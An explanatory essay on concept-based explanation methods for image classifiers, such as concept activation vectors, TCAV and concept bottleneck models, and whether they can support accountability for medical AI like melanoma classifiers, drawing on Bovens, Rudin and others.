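# Concept-based explanations of image models as a basis for accountability

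## Image models, concepts and accountability

Concept-based explanation is a branch of explainable artificial intelligence, the field that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. Much of the work concerns models that classify images. It explains a model's output in terms of concepts instead of pixels. A concept is a feature of an image that people can name and recognise, such as "irregular border" in a photograph of a mole. Researchers have tried the approach on identifying birds, grading arthritis in knee x-rays, and telling melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from ordinary harmless moles (nevi). Some also hope that once people can see which features drove a decision, they can hold someone answerable for it.

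### From pixels to a class score

An image classifier receives a colour photograph as a grid of numbers, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 150,528 of these values. The first and largest part of the network, its backbone, slides small filters across the grid. Each filter is a small table of weights that produces a high value wherever the patch beneath it resembles the pattern in those weights. Later layers apply more filters to the results of earlier ones, combining responses to edges and colours into responses to textures and whole objects. Each filter in the last layer produces its own grid of values, which the backbone averages into a single number. The backbone of ResNet-18, a small and widely used network, produces 512 of these averages, which engineers call features.

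The last step is arithmetic that a patient reader could do by hand. The network multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the products:

melanoma score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₅₁₂f₅₁₂ + b

Here f₁ to f₅₁₂ are the features, w₁ to w₅₁₂ are the weights for melanoma, and b is a constant. A different set of weights gives the nevus score, and a standard formula turns the two scores into probabilities. If the melanoma score is 2.0 and the nevus score is 0.5, the model outputs "melanoma" with a probability of about 82%.

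Anyone who has the file can print every weight, but the result is a statement like "feature 37 had the value 2.1 and a weight of 0.8", and feature 37 has no name. Training adjusts millions of weights until the network makes few mistakes on its training photographs, and nothing in that process ties a feature to anything a dermatologist would recognise. A clinical sign may be spread over dozens of features, and a single feature may respond both to a dark lesion edge and to a ruler that a clinic laid beside the mole.

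Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, describe the difficulty as a mismatch between two vector spaces, one whose axes are the model's pixels and internal activations and one whose axes are the concepts people think with. They treat interpreting a model as finding a function from the first space to the second, and accept that any such function will leave out some human concepts. Publishing a model's weights describes it fully in its own space but does not translate that description into human concepts. A network can therefore be called a "black-box model" even if its code and weights are public, because its users cannot follow how it gets from input to output.

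### A patch on the image or a named feature

When a model correctly classifies a photograph of a melanoma, the usual way to explain the result is a saliency map, a heat map of the image regions that most affected the output. The simplest kind colours each pixel by how much the melanoma score would change if that pixel changed slightly (the derivative of the score with respect to the pixel). Grad-CAM, a popular variant, does the calculation on the backbone's feature maps instead and produces a coarser patch. In the melanoma photograph, that patch might cover the lower left of the mole.

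The map shows a dermatologist which part of the image influenced the decision, but not which feature in that part mattered. The lower left might contain an irregular pigment network (the mesh of brown lines visible through a dermatoscope, a skin magnifier), a ragged border, a bluish haze or a stray hair, and the map could look the same in each case. A concept-based explanation of the same decision might read "irregular pigment network 0.91, blue-white veil 0.12". The dermatologist can then look at the mole and agree or disagree.

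Such lists can come close to what doctors already use. In *A two-step concept-based approach for enhanced interpretability and trust*, a study of skin lesion diagnosis, the concepts the system most often predicted for melanoma included multiple colours, irregular borders, an atypical pigment network and asymmetry. For nevi, they included uniform colour, well-defined borders and a regular network. The study also shows a misdiagnosed image for which the predicted symmetry did not fit the diagnosis. Such a mismatch, which has no equivalent in a heat map, gives a doctor a reason to look again.

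Saliency maps can be especially misleading for moles. *Explainability agreement between dermatologists and five visual explanations techniques*, a study of melanoma classifiers, reports that many saliency methods depend little on what the network has learned and often behave like edge detectors. Doctors look for signs of melanoma at the edge of a mole, so a map that only traces the outline can be mistaken for clinical insight. In the study's own experiment, however, most of the techniques missed the lesion borders, and only Grad-CAM did well on them. Grad-CAM may also highlight broad regions where a doctor would want a precise structure, according to *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision*, a 2026 review.

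Kim and colleagues tested whether people can interpret saliency maps. They took photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, wrote a caption into each image, and trained four networks on versions of this set that differed in how often the captions were wrong. They then ran the networks on photographs without captions to find out whether each network depended on the picture or the caption. Fifty crowd workers studied saliency maps and rated how much the picture and the caption had mattered to the model. They got the right answer 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were about as confident when wrong as when right. The 52% figure shouldn't be applied to clinics, because the workers were not doctors and the maps came from two methods from 2017. Still, the caption was at the bottom of the picture, so its location alone should have made it easy to identify, whereas the features that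 might explain a model's classification of a mole can overlap.

Heat maps are nonetheless the dominant form of explanation. *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools*, a systematic review, found 26 papers that used explainable AI in diagnostic tools for skin cancer. Seventeen offered image-based explanations, seven of them with Grad-CAM, and only eight offered text explanations that used concepts familiar to dermatologists.

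A score labelled "irregular pigment network" could in principle track the ruler in the image instead of the pigment network. Whether it measures the network depends on how the developers produced it. This is a weakness of explanations in words, because people believe the label and take the score as a finding about the network.

### Explaining a finished model, or building one around concepts

Developers can get a concept-based explanation in two ways. They can work out which concepts a finished model's output depends on without changing the model, which is a post-hoc explanation. Or they can build a model that must reach its answer through concepts. *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* makes the same distinction in medicine, between post-hoc and intrinsic explanation, and classifies heat maps as post-hoc.

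The best-known post-hoc tool is the concept activation vector (CAV) of Kim and colleagues. An analyst collects images that show a concept, such as stripes, along with random images for contrast, and finds the direction in the model's feature space that separates the two groups. If a small step in that direction raises the "zebra" score, the model is sensitive to stripes. The method needs no retraining, so a hospital can use it on an accurate model it already owns. However, the explanation comes from a separate calculation and can misdescribe the model, which Kim and colleagues list among the challenges of any post-hoc method.

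A concept bottleneck model (CBM) first scores a set of named concepts and then predicts from those scores alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) introduces the design with the example of a radiologist grading knee arthritis. She might want to know whether the model treated the joint space as too narrow, or whether its grade would change if she told it that the x-ray showed a bone spur. An ordinary network predicts the grade directly from pixels, so she has no way to give it that information. In a CBM, she can intervene by overwriting the bone-spur score and see whether the grade changes. However, someone has to choose the concepts, and the model has no legitimate way to use a sign that is missing from the list.

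The idea is older than today's networks, though two early papers used it for recognition rather than explanation. Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*, used 50 classes of animals and 85 attributes that people associate with them, so that a system could recognise an animal from its description without having seen any training photographs of it. Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009), in *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, trained 65 classifiers for describable traits such as hair colour and age, and used the results to decide whether two photographs showed the same person. This cut the error rate on a standard test by about 24% from the previous best. They observed that many cues to a person's identity are hard to describe concisely, so they added classifiers for resemblance to particular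 people's eyes, noses and mouths. A list of dermatological terms may well have the same gaps.

Networks that learned straight from pixels soon overtook these systems in accuracy, which, as Koh and colleagues recount, led to a belief that using concepts reduced performance. CAVs, presented at a conference in 2018, avoided the problem by leaving the accurate model unchanged. The 2020 paper on CBMs challenged the belief directly, reporting accuracy comparable to ordinary networks on its x-ray and bird tasks.

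Interest then grew quickly. Knab, Steinmann and colleagues reviewed more than 100 papers on CBMs in their survey *What's in the Bottle?* (May 2026). Two were from 2020, 2 from 2021, 6 from 2022, 11 from 2023, 33 from 2024 and 50 from 2025. They credit part of the acceleration to language and vision-language models, which can propose and detect concepts at a scale human annotators could not match. The count leaves out most post-hoc work, and it measures research publications rather than use in hospitals.

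### What accountability requires

The political scientist Mark Bovens complained that people use the word "accountability" loosely. His *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), written for the study of European government, deliberately defines it narrowly, as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These can be formal, such as a fine or a disciplinary measure, or informal, such as a ruined reputation. The consequences need not follow, but for Bovens their possibility distinguishes being held to account from merely providing information.

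Suppose a model labels a mole a nevus, a dermatologist sends the patient home, and the mole turns out to be a melanoma. If the patient complains to a medical disciplinary tribunal, the tribunal is the forum and the dermatologist is the actor. Before another forum, the actor might be the hospital that bought the system or the company that built it. The model itself cannot be the actor, since it has no obligations and cannot face consequences.

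The definition also makes conduct the subject of the account. The tribunal wants to know why the dermatologist relied on the output. A list of concept scores does not answer that, but it can supply evidence. *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, which divides the relation into giving reasons, debate and judgement, and consequences, quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen's view that accountability includes establishing facts and assigning causality. Concept scores could help with that part. If the record from that day reads "regular pigment network 0.90" and the photograph plainly shows an irregular one, the tribunal can ask the dermatologist about that specific discrepancy. A record that reads "nevus, 82%" gives the tribunal much less to ask about.

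Transparency, meaning that information is available, is easy to confuse with accountability. Bovens treats it as an important prerequisite for accountability but insists that it is not enough, because open information does not guarantee that any particular forum will scrutinise it. A company that displays concept scores on every screen has become more transparent, but it may still not have to answer to anyone.

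Trust is an attitude of the user. A doctor can trust a system that no one is answerable for, or distrust one whose maker is strictly inspected. An explanation can also increase a user's trust without justifying it.

Legal liability is narrower than accountability in one way, because a court is only one kind of forum. Bovens also describes inspectors, auditors and professional bodies, each of which asks for different information and applies different standards. Liability is wider in another way, because product liability law can oblige a manufacturer to pay for a defect without anyone having to justify a decision.

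### The claim that better concepts improve accountability

*Improving AI models' ability to explain their predictions*, a March 2026 announcement from MIT News, describes a method for converting an existing image model into a concept bottleneck model (CBM) using concepts the model has already learned. Researchers at MIT and the Polytechnic University of Milan developed the method. Antonio De Santis, the lead author, says that because it uses better concepts, it can raise accuracy and "ultimately improve the accountability of black-box AI models".

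The comparisons that MIT News reports, on tasks such as identifying bird species and skin lesions, concern accuracy and the quality of the explanations, so they bear on the information that an actor could give a forum. For that information to improve accountability in Bovens's sense, the scores must reflect what the model relied on, and the concept names must mean the same thing to a doctor as they do in the model. People must also be able to judge better with the scores than without them, and someone must have a duty to produce the scores when a forum asks.

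De Santis acknowledges part of this. He says that black-box models still outperform his, and that a model that must work through concepts "might secretly use concepts we are unaware of", a problem researchers call leakage. His team limits each prediction to five concepts to contain leakage, but regards the problem as unsolved. Because of leakage, the dermatologist before the tribunal could cite "regular pigment network" in good faith as the reason for the model's output and be wrong.

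## Deciding whether the case calls for an explanation

Concept scores might mislead a tribunal, so they are worth producing only if somebody needs them. A hospital can answer many questions about a medical model from test results, and others from ordinary notes. Before it pays for an explanation, it should work out who could ask for an account and what they would want to know.

### Who asks, and for what

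At least five forums might take an interest in the melanoma that the model labelled a nevus.

| Forum | What it asks | Evidence that answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Why did you tell me the mole was harmless? | A reason for this case, in words she can follow and dispute |
| Clinician | Should I accept this output for this patient, given that I see something different? | A reason for this case, plus test results on similar patients |
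| Hospital | Is the model accurate enough on our patients to buy and keep? | Test results from its own clinics, plus a general description of the model |
| Regulator | Is the product safe wherever the company sells it, and does the company know how it fails? | Test results from several sites, plus a general description of the model |
| Court | Who did what, was it reasonable, and what caused the harm? | A record of who did what, plus a reason for this case if the cause is in dispute |

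A reason for this case connects one output to whatever produced it. A general description of the model covers its training data, intended patients and known weaknesses. The hospital needs evidence both to question the vendor and to answer to the court.

The patient's row is the hardest to fill. Ploug and Holm (2025) argue in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI* that current concepts of explainability cannot accommodate patients' interests. Scores in dermatological vocabulary, such as "atypical pigment network 0.12", mean little to patients who don't know the terms, so the dermatologist would have to explain them.

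### When a forum can demand a reason

Explanations take time and money, so people don't demand them for every decision. In *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) examined when American law and social norms oblige people to explain their decisions, and found three conditions. The decision must have affected someone other than the decision-maker. Knowing whether it was a mistake must be useful, for instance because the injured person could get compensation or because the next decision could go better. And there must be some reason to suspect a mistake, such as a doubtful input, a baffling outcome or a decision-maker with an incentive to behave badly. These conditions are matters of degree. Less suspicion is needed if the injury is serious and a court could clearly redress it.

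The missed melanoma meets all three conditions. A harmless mole that the model correctly labelled a nevus does not meet the third, and few people would want that label explained. Doctors don't explain every diagnosis either. Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that a doctor who explained each one to a colleague might make fewer mistakes but would see fewer patients, so only newly qualified doctors have to explain themselves to seniors.

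Software complicates this decision because nobody knows at the time which lesions labelled "nevus" will turn out to be melanomas. A doctor can explain her reasons later, though not always accurately, but a model's decisions leave no record unless its designers made it save one. A hospital that wants to be able to explain one case in ten thousand therefore has to store the photograph, intermediate scores and output for all ten thousand.

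Doshi-Velez and colleagues also specify what an explanation has to answer. For the mole, their three questions become:

- Was the border one of the main factors in the output?
- Would the output have changed if the border had been different?
- Why did the model call this mole a nevus and a very similar one a melanoma?

They argue that people can answer such questions by varying the input and watching the output, without tracing signals through the network. Formally, an explanation of the model's prediction ŷ for an image *x* is a simple rule that makes its own prediction, ỹ. The rule is faithful near *x* if ỹ and ŷ agree for *x* and for small changes to *x*. An auditor can count how often the two predictions agree and find the cases where they don't.

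Factors are hard to define for image models because a court asks about something like a border, while the model receives pixels. Doshi-Velez and colleagues recommend that designers list the relevant terms in advance and train the system on examples labelled with them, which is close to a specification for concept-based explanation. A saliency map cannot show whether a different border would have changed the decision, because it has no term for "border" that anyone could change.

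The recommendation is weak in litigation, where the parties often decide which terms are relevant only after the harm. If the tribunal asks whether a ruler in the photograph affected the output and nobody put "ruler" on the list, the concept scores are no help until someone collects new examples. It is also difficult to test how the output would change if a single feature were different. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that checking whether a system that reads faces depends on gender would require a second face that matched the first in everything except gender. It would be just as hard to find a second mole that differed from the first only in its border.

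Sometimes the law doesn't require an explanation. Under American product liability law, a person injured by a poorly designed product can recover damages without showing how the manufacturer arrived at the design, though she still has to show that the product caused the injury.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks courts and hospitals should not use black-box models, even with explanations. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that developers should instead build models that are interpretable by design, so that the calculation itself is the explanation.

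Rudin's central argument is that post-hoc explanations can't be fully faithful to the model they explain. A typical post-hoc explanation is a second, simpler model that approximates the original. If it matched the original perfectly, she argues, nobody would need the original. So it must be wrong in some cases, and the user can't tell which. If an explanation is right in 90% of cases, a dermatologist doesn't know whether the mole she is examining is among the other 10%.

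Even an explanation that matches a model's outputs perfectly might not describe how the model produces them. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the outputs of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether people will reoffend, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that age and criminal history correlate with race, so a model that uses race can reproduce the predictions of one that does not. The pattern ProPublica found in the outputs therefore did not show that COMPAS itself used race.

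How much of this applies to concepts depends on the method. A simple model fitted to predict a classifier's outputs from dermatologists' labels has exactly the COMPAS problem. If blue-white veil tends to occur together with multiple colours, the simple model may give weight to the veil for outputs that the classifier based on colour. A concept activation vector (CAV), by contrast, measures how the real model's score responds to a step in the model's own feature space. "Must be wrong" is too strong for a CAV, though a correct measurement can still leave out most of the model or be labelled with the wrong concept.

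Rudin's complaint about saliency maps does not apply to concept-based explanations. In her example, a photograph of a husky, the map explaining "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map explaining "transverse flute". "Irregular border" and "regular border" are at least different claims about the same region, and a doctor can disagree with one of them. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* reports that heat maps were consistently worse than radiologists at locating disease on x-rays. That result does not carry over to concept scores either, so they need to be tested separately.

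A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is closer to what Rudin wants, since it actually computes its answer from the concept scores. But a deep network produces those scores from the pixels, and nobody can follow that part. Rudin's own example for images has a similar limit. Its network compares parts of a bird with parts of birds in its training photographs and adds up the similarities, but it has to learn what counts as similar.

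She also argues that the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is largely a myth. Her best evidence comes from tables of meaningful variables. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, yet a list of three rules about age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about equally well on data from one Florida county. Her theoretical reason is what she calls the Rashomon set, the set of all models that do nearly as well as the best one:

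R(ε) = {f : error(f) ≤ error(best) + ε}

Here ε is the small loss of accuracy one would tolerate. With finite data this set is often large, and a large set probably contains an interpretable model.

The evidence is weaker for photographs. Rudin reports that the bird networks were approximately as accurate as the black boxes they were based on, but De Santis, whose team converts image models into CBMs, says that black boxes still outperform his CBMs. The Rashomon argument makes it plausible that an accurate concept model for moles could exist, but it doesn't show that anyone has one.

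Her policy proposals allow for this. The stronger one would forbid a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker one would require whoever introduces a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. A hospital could adopt the weaker proposal without waiting for legislation, by asking the vendor how the best available CBM scored on the same test photographs. The vendor would need to justify a black box that was only half a percentage point more accurate, while a ten-point advantage would leave the hospital to weigh accuracy against interpretability.

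Rudin also argues that people who use a model often have information it lacks, and concepts can help show them what is missing. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to factor that in themselves, and Rudin thinks many of them may not know this. Similarly, a patient may mention that her mole has doubled in size since the spring, and the dermatologist needs to know whether the output already reflects that. If the model is a CBM and "recent growth" is not among its concepts, the dermatologist can see that it had no proper way to take growth into account, which a heat map would not show.

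### Whether testing can carry the weight

Other critics conclude instead from the same weaknesses that, if explanations are unreliable, people should stop relying on them and test the model properly.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam made a prominent case against current explanations in 2021. According to *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025), they accept that explanation techniques can help people understand a model in general, but not that these techniques help with single cases. The user often can't tell whether the explanation of one output is sensible, and falls back on intuition.

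Cinà and colleagues reply that this mostly affects certain kinds of data, such as images. A pixel means nothing alone, so when a heat map highlights a kidney, the doctor can't know that the model recognised one. But with hospital records, if an explanation singles out a patient's glucose level, the doctor knows what glucose is and can judge whether it should matter.

Concept scores fall somewhere between the two. "Blue-white veil 0.85" has a clear meaning, as a glucose level does, and the dermatologist can look for the veil. But a laboratory measured the glucose independently of the model, whereas the veil score is itself a model output. If she sees a veil, she knows the score is right but not that the veil produced it. So the reply works for concepts only after someone has checked the scores separately.

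*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) reports that Ghassemi and her co-authors also hold that an explanation is not a justification. Knowing how a model reached "nevus" does not show that the doctor should believe it. This applies fully to concept-based explanations, and it holds even when an explanation is perfectly faithful. Concepts do have one advantage, because dermatologists already associate some of these features with melanoma and can use that knowledge. But they still need test results to know how often the model is right when it gives such concept scores.

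The broader argument for testing is that medicine already relies on things it can't fully explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing its mechanism, and why lithium stabilises mood remains uncertain. An experienced doctor's judgement is also hard to inspect. Persuasive theories, moreover, have done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return, but trials showed otherwise. On this view, a hospital that picks a less accurate model because it is easier to understand will miss cancers for the sake of an explanation that may be false.

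That last point is fair, and no one should hold a model to a standard that no dermatologist meets. The comparison with drugs is less convincing. Cinà and colleagues observe that medicine demands different levels of understanding for different tools. For example, only specialists may operate radiography machines, because those machines can fail in ways that the operator has to control. They add that AI models can lose reliability when the input data change and can depend on spurious correlations. Unlike an aspirin tablet, whose chemistry is the same in every town, a classifier used in a new town may receive images taken with a different camera and without rulers in them.

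Rudin describes a case of this kind. Zech and colleagues found that their network for reading chest x-rays was picking up on the word "portable", which appeared in the image and described the equipment. Such a network could get excellent results in a test at a hospital with the same practices. A test elsewhere might reveal that something was wrong, but not what. Rudin is too optimistic in claiming that an interpretable model, or even an explained black box, would have exposed the problem. Hatherley and colleagues, who defend post-hoc explanations, cite research suggesting that such explanations may fail to reveal spurious correlations. A concept-based explanation would also miss this one if its list of concepts didn't include "text in image".

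A much-discussed pneumonia model illustrates the disagreement between the two camps. It predicted that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia than other patients. The pattern was real, since hospitals sent asthmatics straight to intensive care and the extra treatment saved lives. Using the model to decide who needed intensive care could have killed people. Its developers concluded that they should use a less accurate model whose weights they could read and correct. Defenders of testing answer that the model was right about who dies under current care, and that the fault lay in using it to answer a different question. They have a point about the fault, but an accuracy score on the original data would not have revealed it, and someone had to check how asthma affected the model's predictions.

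Cinà and colleagues think developers need not choose between testing a model and explaining it. Models should be thoroughly evaluated anyway, and explanations can reduce the cost by letting developers discard an implausible model before a long and expensive trial. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote argues that opacity is a problem insofar as it threatens either of two goals, ensuring that a model works beyond the data it was developed on and getting good decisions from doctors and machines together. Fairness may be another reason to want an explanation. Babic and colleagues, who think the enthusiasm for explainability in healthcare is overstated, would still accept a less accurate but interpretable model in certain contexts for the sake of procedural fairness, according to the trade publication HealthExec.

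### What an imperfect explanation is good for

Hatherley and colleagues accept that post-hoc explanations only approximate what a black box does, but deny that this makes the explanations useless. Human experts often give explanations that don't match how they reached their judgements, and people still rely on those explanations. On this account, an explanation's value to a clinician depends on whether it helps her predict how the output would change with different inputs, and whether she makes better decisions with it.

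In one study, radiologists using saliency maps did better than radiologists who saw only the model's output. That result can't be assumed to hold for concept scores, which need their own reader studies. A doctor's trust is no substitute for accuracy, and explanations don't consistently increase that trust. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) reviewed ten studies and found that explanations raised trust in only five.

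Hatherley and colleagues argue that a post-hoc explanation can help a clinician justify her own decision, even though it may not justify the model's output. They draw on Mark Theunissen and Jacob Browning, who propose combining such explanations with "institutional explanations", meaning information about why anyone should trust the company and engineers behind the system, what they did to avoid bias and how they worked with its users. This focus on the clinician's decision fits Bovens's account of accountability, which is about conduct. A dermatologist might tell the tribunal that the output listed a regular pigment network, that she looked and saw one, and that the system had missed few melanomas in the hospital's tests. That could be a good defence of what she did even if the model had responded to something else.

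A justification would not tell the manufacturer what to fix. In a note, Hatherley and colleagues themselves give the example of a manager who turns down a proposal by pleading lack of money when he is really worried about his own position. Lack of money is a good justification, but finding the money won't change his mind. Similarly, if the model went wrong because of a ruler in the image, retraining it on better examples of pigment networks may achieve nothing.

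Rudin and her critics are therefore partly arguing about different forums. An approximate explanation can help a clinician if studies show that she makes better decisions with it. But a court that wants to know what caused an output cannot rely on an explanation that is merely plausible, whether it is a heat map or a list of concepts.

### Sorting the questions

Two melanoma classifiers in the same Rashomon set could have identical results on everything the hospital has measured, even if one relies on pigment networks and borders and the other on the rulers that nurses lay beside suspicious moles. Validation alone can settle a question if the answer is the same for both models. If the answers could differ, someone has to find out what the model relied on.

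Validation is enough for questions like these:

- How many melanomas does the model miss at this hospital?
- Does it miss more of them on dark skin than on light skin?
- Do patients fare better when dermatologists use it?

Explaining one case would be a poor way to answer any of these questions. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that some kinds of error and discrimination show up only in aggregate, but that aggregate evidence can't assign blame for a particular decision. If the tribunal learns that the model misses 8 melanomas in 100, it still doesn't know why the model missed this one.

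These questions need evidence of what the model relied on:

- Why did it miss this melanoma, and would a correct score for the border have changed the output?
- Did something that should have played no part, such as a ruler, decide the case?
- Does the output already take account of what the doctor knows about the patient?
- What should the manufacturer change to prevent a repeat?

The question of whether the model will work at a new clinic starts on the second list and moves to the first once the clinic has tested the model on enough of its own patients. The questions of who saw the output and what they did next are on neither list, because they can be answered only from a record made at the time.

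For the second list, a heat map is rarely enough, and a concept score is only a possible answer until someone has checked it against the model. Without that check, the hospital should say that it doesn't know the answer, and use the model only for the kinds of patients and equipment for which it has test results. It should also keep a doctor in charge of the decision, because a dermatologist who examines the mole herself may catch an error that nobody can explain. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

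## Asking a finished model which concepts it relies on

A hospital that suspects its melanoma classifier of reacting to rulers in its images can rarely have the classifier rebuilt, because it bought a finished product. An auditor has to work out from that product which concepts the outputs depend on. Auditors usually start with Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), the procedure for which Kim and colleagues devised the concept activation vector (CAV).

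### TCAV step by step

Suppose the auditor wants to know whether an irregular pigment network counts towards "melanoma". She collects photographs that show such a network, and random photographs for contrast. The model's developers need not have thought of the concept, because her photographs define it. A few dozen may be enough; in one test, Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures per concept, which they found with an image search engine.

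She then picks a layer, *l*, and runs both sets of photographs through the network up to that layer, which turns each photograph *x* into a list of numbers, f(x). A linear classifier finds the flat boundary that best separates the concept photographs' lists from the random ones. The CAV, written v, is the vector of length 1 that is perpendicular to this boundary and points towards the concept's side.

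Next come photographs of melanomas. For each one, the auditor calculates how fast the melanoma score would rise if the features moved a tiny distance ε along v:

S(x) = lim (ε→0) [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v

The function h is the rest of the network, which turns the features at layer *l* into the melanoma score, and ∇h (the gradient) lists how strongly that score responds to each feature. The dot means she multiplies matching entries and adds up the products. If the layer had only two features, with a CAV of (0.6, 0.8) and a gradient of (1.0, −0.5), S would be 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.8 × (−0.5) = 0.2. A positive value means a little more "irregular network" would raise the melanoma score for this photograph.

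The TCAV score is the share of melanoma photographs for which S is positive:

TCAV = (number of melanoma photographs with S(x) > 0) / (number of melanoma photographs)

If S is positive for 150 of 200 melanomas, the score is 0.75.

The last step checks whether the concept's direction is meaningful, since a linear classifier will produce a vector for any two sets of photographs, even random ones. The auditor repeats the calculation with new random photographs, typically 500 times, and uses a *t*-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5, the value she would expect if the direction were meaningless. A common variant compares the concept's scores with those of CAVs built entirely from random images. When Kim and colleagues examined a network that recognises zebras, the concept "dotted" scored high at one layer, but the test correctly ruled it out.

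The 0.75 is a fraction of photographs and doesn't reflect how large each effect is, so a melanoma whose score would barely move counts as much as one whose score would jump. A small effect can also pass the *t*-test. If the fraction varies by about 0.1 from run to run, an average of 0.52 over 500 runs would pass comfortably.

The TCAV score also depends on the layer. In the ResNet-18 described at the start, the final step multiplies 512 features by fixed weights. The gradient at that layer is the list of weights, so S is the same for every photograph and the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. A score of 0.75 has to come from an earlier layer. An audit report that gives a score without its layer is therefore hard to interpret.

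Kim and colleagues suggest a relative CAV for concepts that resemble each other, which replaces the random photographs with photographs of the similar concept. An auditor could compare irregular pigment networks with regular ones. If she used random photographs instead, the resulting direction might mainly reflect whether a pigment network is present rather than how regular it is.

### Captions, aprons and retinas

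Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on the networks they had trained on captioned photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, the same networks whose saliency maps crowd workers could not reliably interpret. Testing the networks on photographs without captions had shown that all of them relied more on the picture than the caption for cabs. For cucumbers, networks trained with less reliable captions relied more on the picture. The TCAV scores closely followed both patterns. This is good evidence that the method can work, though the experimenters already knew to test the caption and could isolate it perfectly.

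On two widely used image classifiers, the scores confirmed that red matters for fire engines and stripes for zebras. They also showed that "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", although nobody had trained the network to recognise gender. An auditor can run this test for any attribute she can illustrate with images.

The medical application used a model that grades photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a treatable eye disease that can cause blindness. Grades run from 0 (no disease) to 4 (the most advanced form), and doctors assign them by looking for signs such as microaneurysms (tiny bulges in blood vessels) and scars from laser treatment. For grade 4, the signs that doctors use got high TCAV scores and an irrelevant sign got a low score. For grade 1, a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade also scored fairly high, which was consistent with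 the model's known tendency to grade mild cases as moderate.

The doctor who reviewed the results said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less weight at grade 1. TCAV offers no way to do so. It gave her a plausible explanation for a recurring error, but a developer would still have to confirm the explanation by changing the model and counting the errors again. Only one expert reviewed the results, so the review shows more about how an audit might go than about how often audits would succeed.

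### Sensitivity is not necessity

A derivative describes what happens after a very small step. It doesn't show whether the model would have given a different answer without the concept, which is what a tribunal would ask about the missed melanoma. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of TCAV and similar methods in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, arguing that the methods cannot show that a concept was necessary or sufficient for an output.

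Their alternative is to erase concepts from the features and run the rest of the network again. In the simplest form of erasure, the auditor removes the part of the feature list z that lies along the concept's direction v:

z′ = z − (z · v)v

If the model outputs "melanoma" for z and "nevus" for z′, the concept was necessary for the "melanoma" output. But several concepts may be redundant, so that erasing any one of them changes nothing. Canizales and colleagues therefore search for two kinds of minimal set, where minimal means that no concept can be dropped without the set losing its defining property. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of concepts that preserves the prediction when every other concept on the list is erased. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set whose erasure changes the prediction.

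In one example, "harbour" alone was sufficient for a model to recognise a ship, and "forest" alone was sufficient for a deer. Both concepts are backgrounds, so the result suggests the kind of shortcut an auditor looks for. In the case of the mole, the auditor would want to know whether "ruler" alone is sufficient for the model to predict "melanoma".

Checking every combination quickly becomes impractical, since 20 concepts have more than a million subsets. The method avoids this by assuming that restoring an erased concept never moves the model away from its original prediction, and the paper offers some empirical support for this assumption. In practice, erasing one concept can also disturb others. If irregular borders and multiple colours usually occur together, their directions in the feature space may overlap, so that removing one removes some of the other. The auditor would then attribute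 the whole effect to the border when colour caused part of it.

### How the auditor's photographs shape the answer

A CAV depends on the photographs used to compute it as well as on the model. Suppose every photograph in the "ruler" set comes from one clinic and the random photographs are holiday pictures. The easiest boundary between them separates skin from beaches, and the resulting vector has little to do with rulers. *Concept activation vectors* (2025) warns that TCAV scores may depend strongly on the "rather arbitrary" choice of contrast images. Photographs of similar moles from the same clinic, without rulers, would make a better contrast.

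*Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes three other ways in which CAVs can mislead. Vectors for the same concept at different layers can have different effects, a vector can mix its concept with others, and it can depend on where in the image the concept appeared. If all the auditor's rulers lie along the bottom edge, her vector may miss a ruler on the left. (Whether a concept detector looks at the right part of the image at all is a separate problem, which needs tests of its own.)

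In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) measured how much the choice of photographs affects an explanation. They explained one finished network, which sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, using two public collections of photographs with labelled objects. A simple method that matches the network's predictions to the labels explained "ice hockey arena" by grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with one collection, and by "plaything" and "road" with the other. Another method, which names single units in the network, gave 60 of 123 units very different names depending on the collection. It named one unit a pool-table detector with the first collection and a horse detector with the second.

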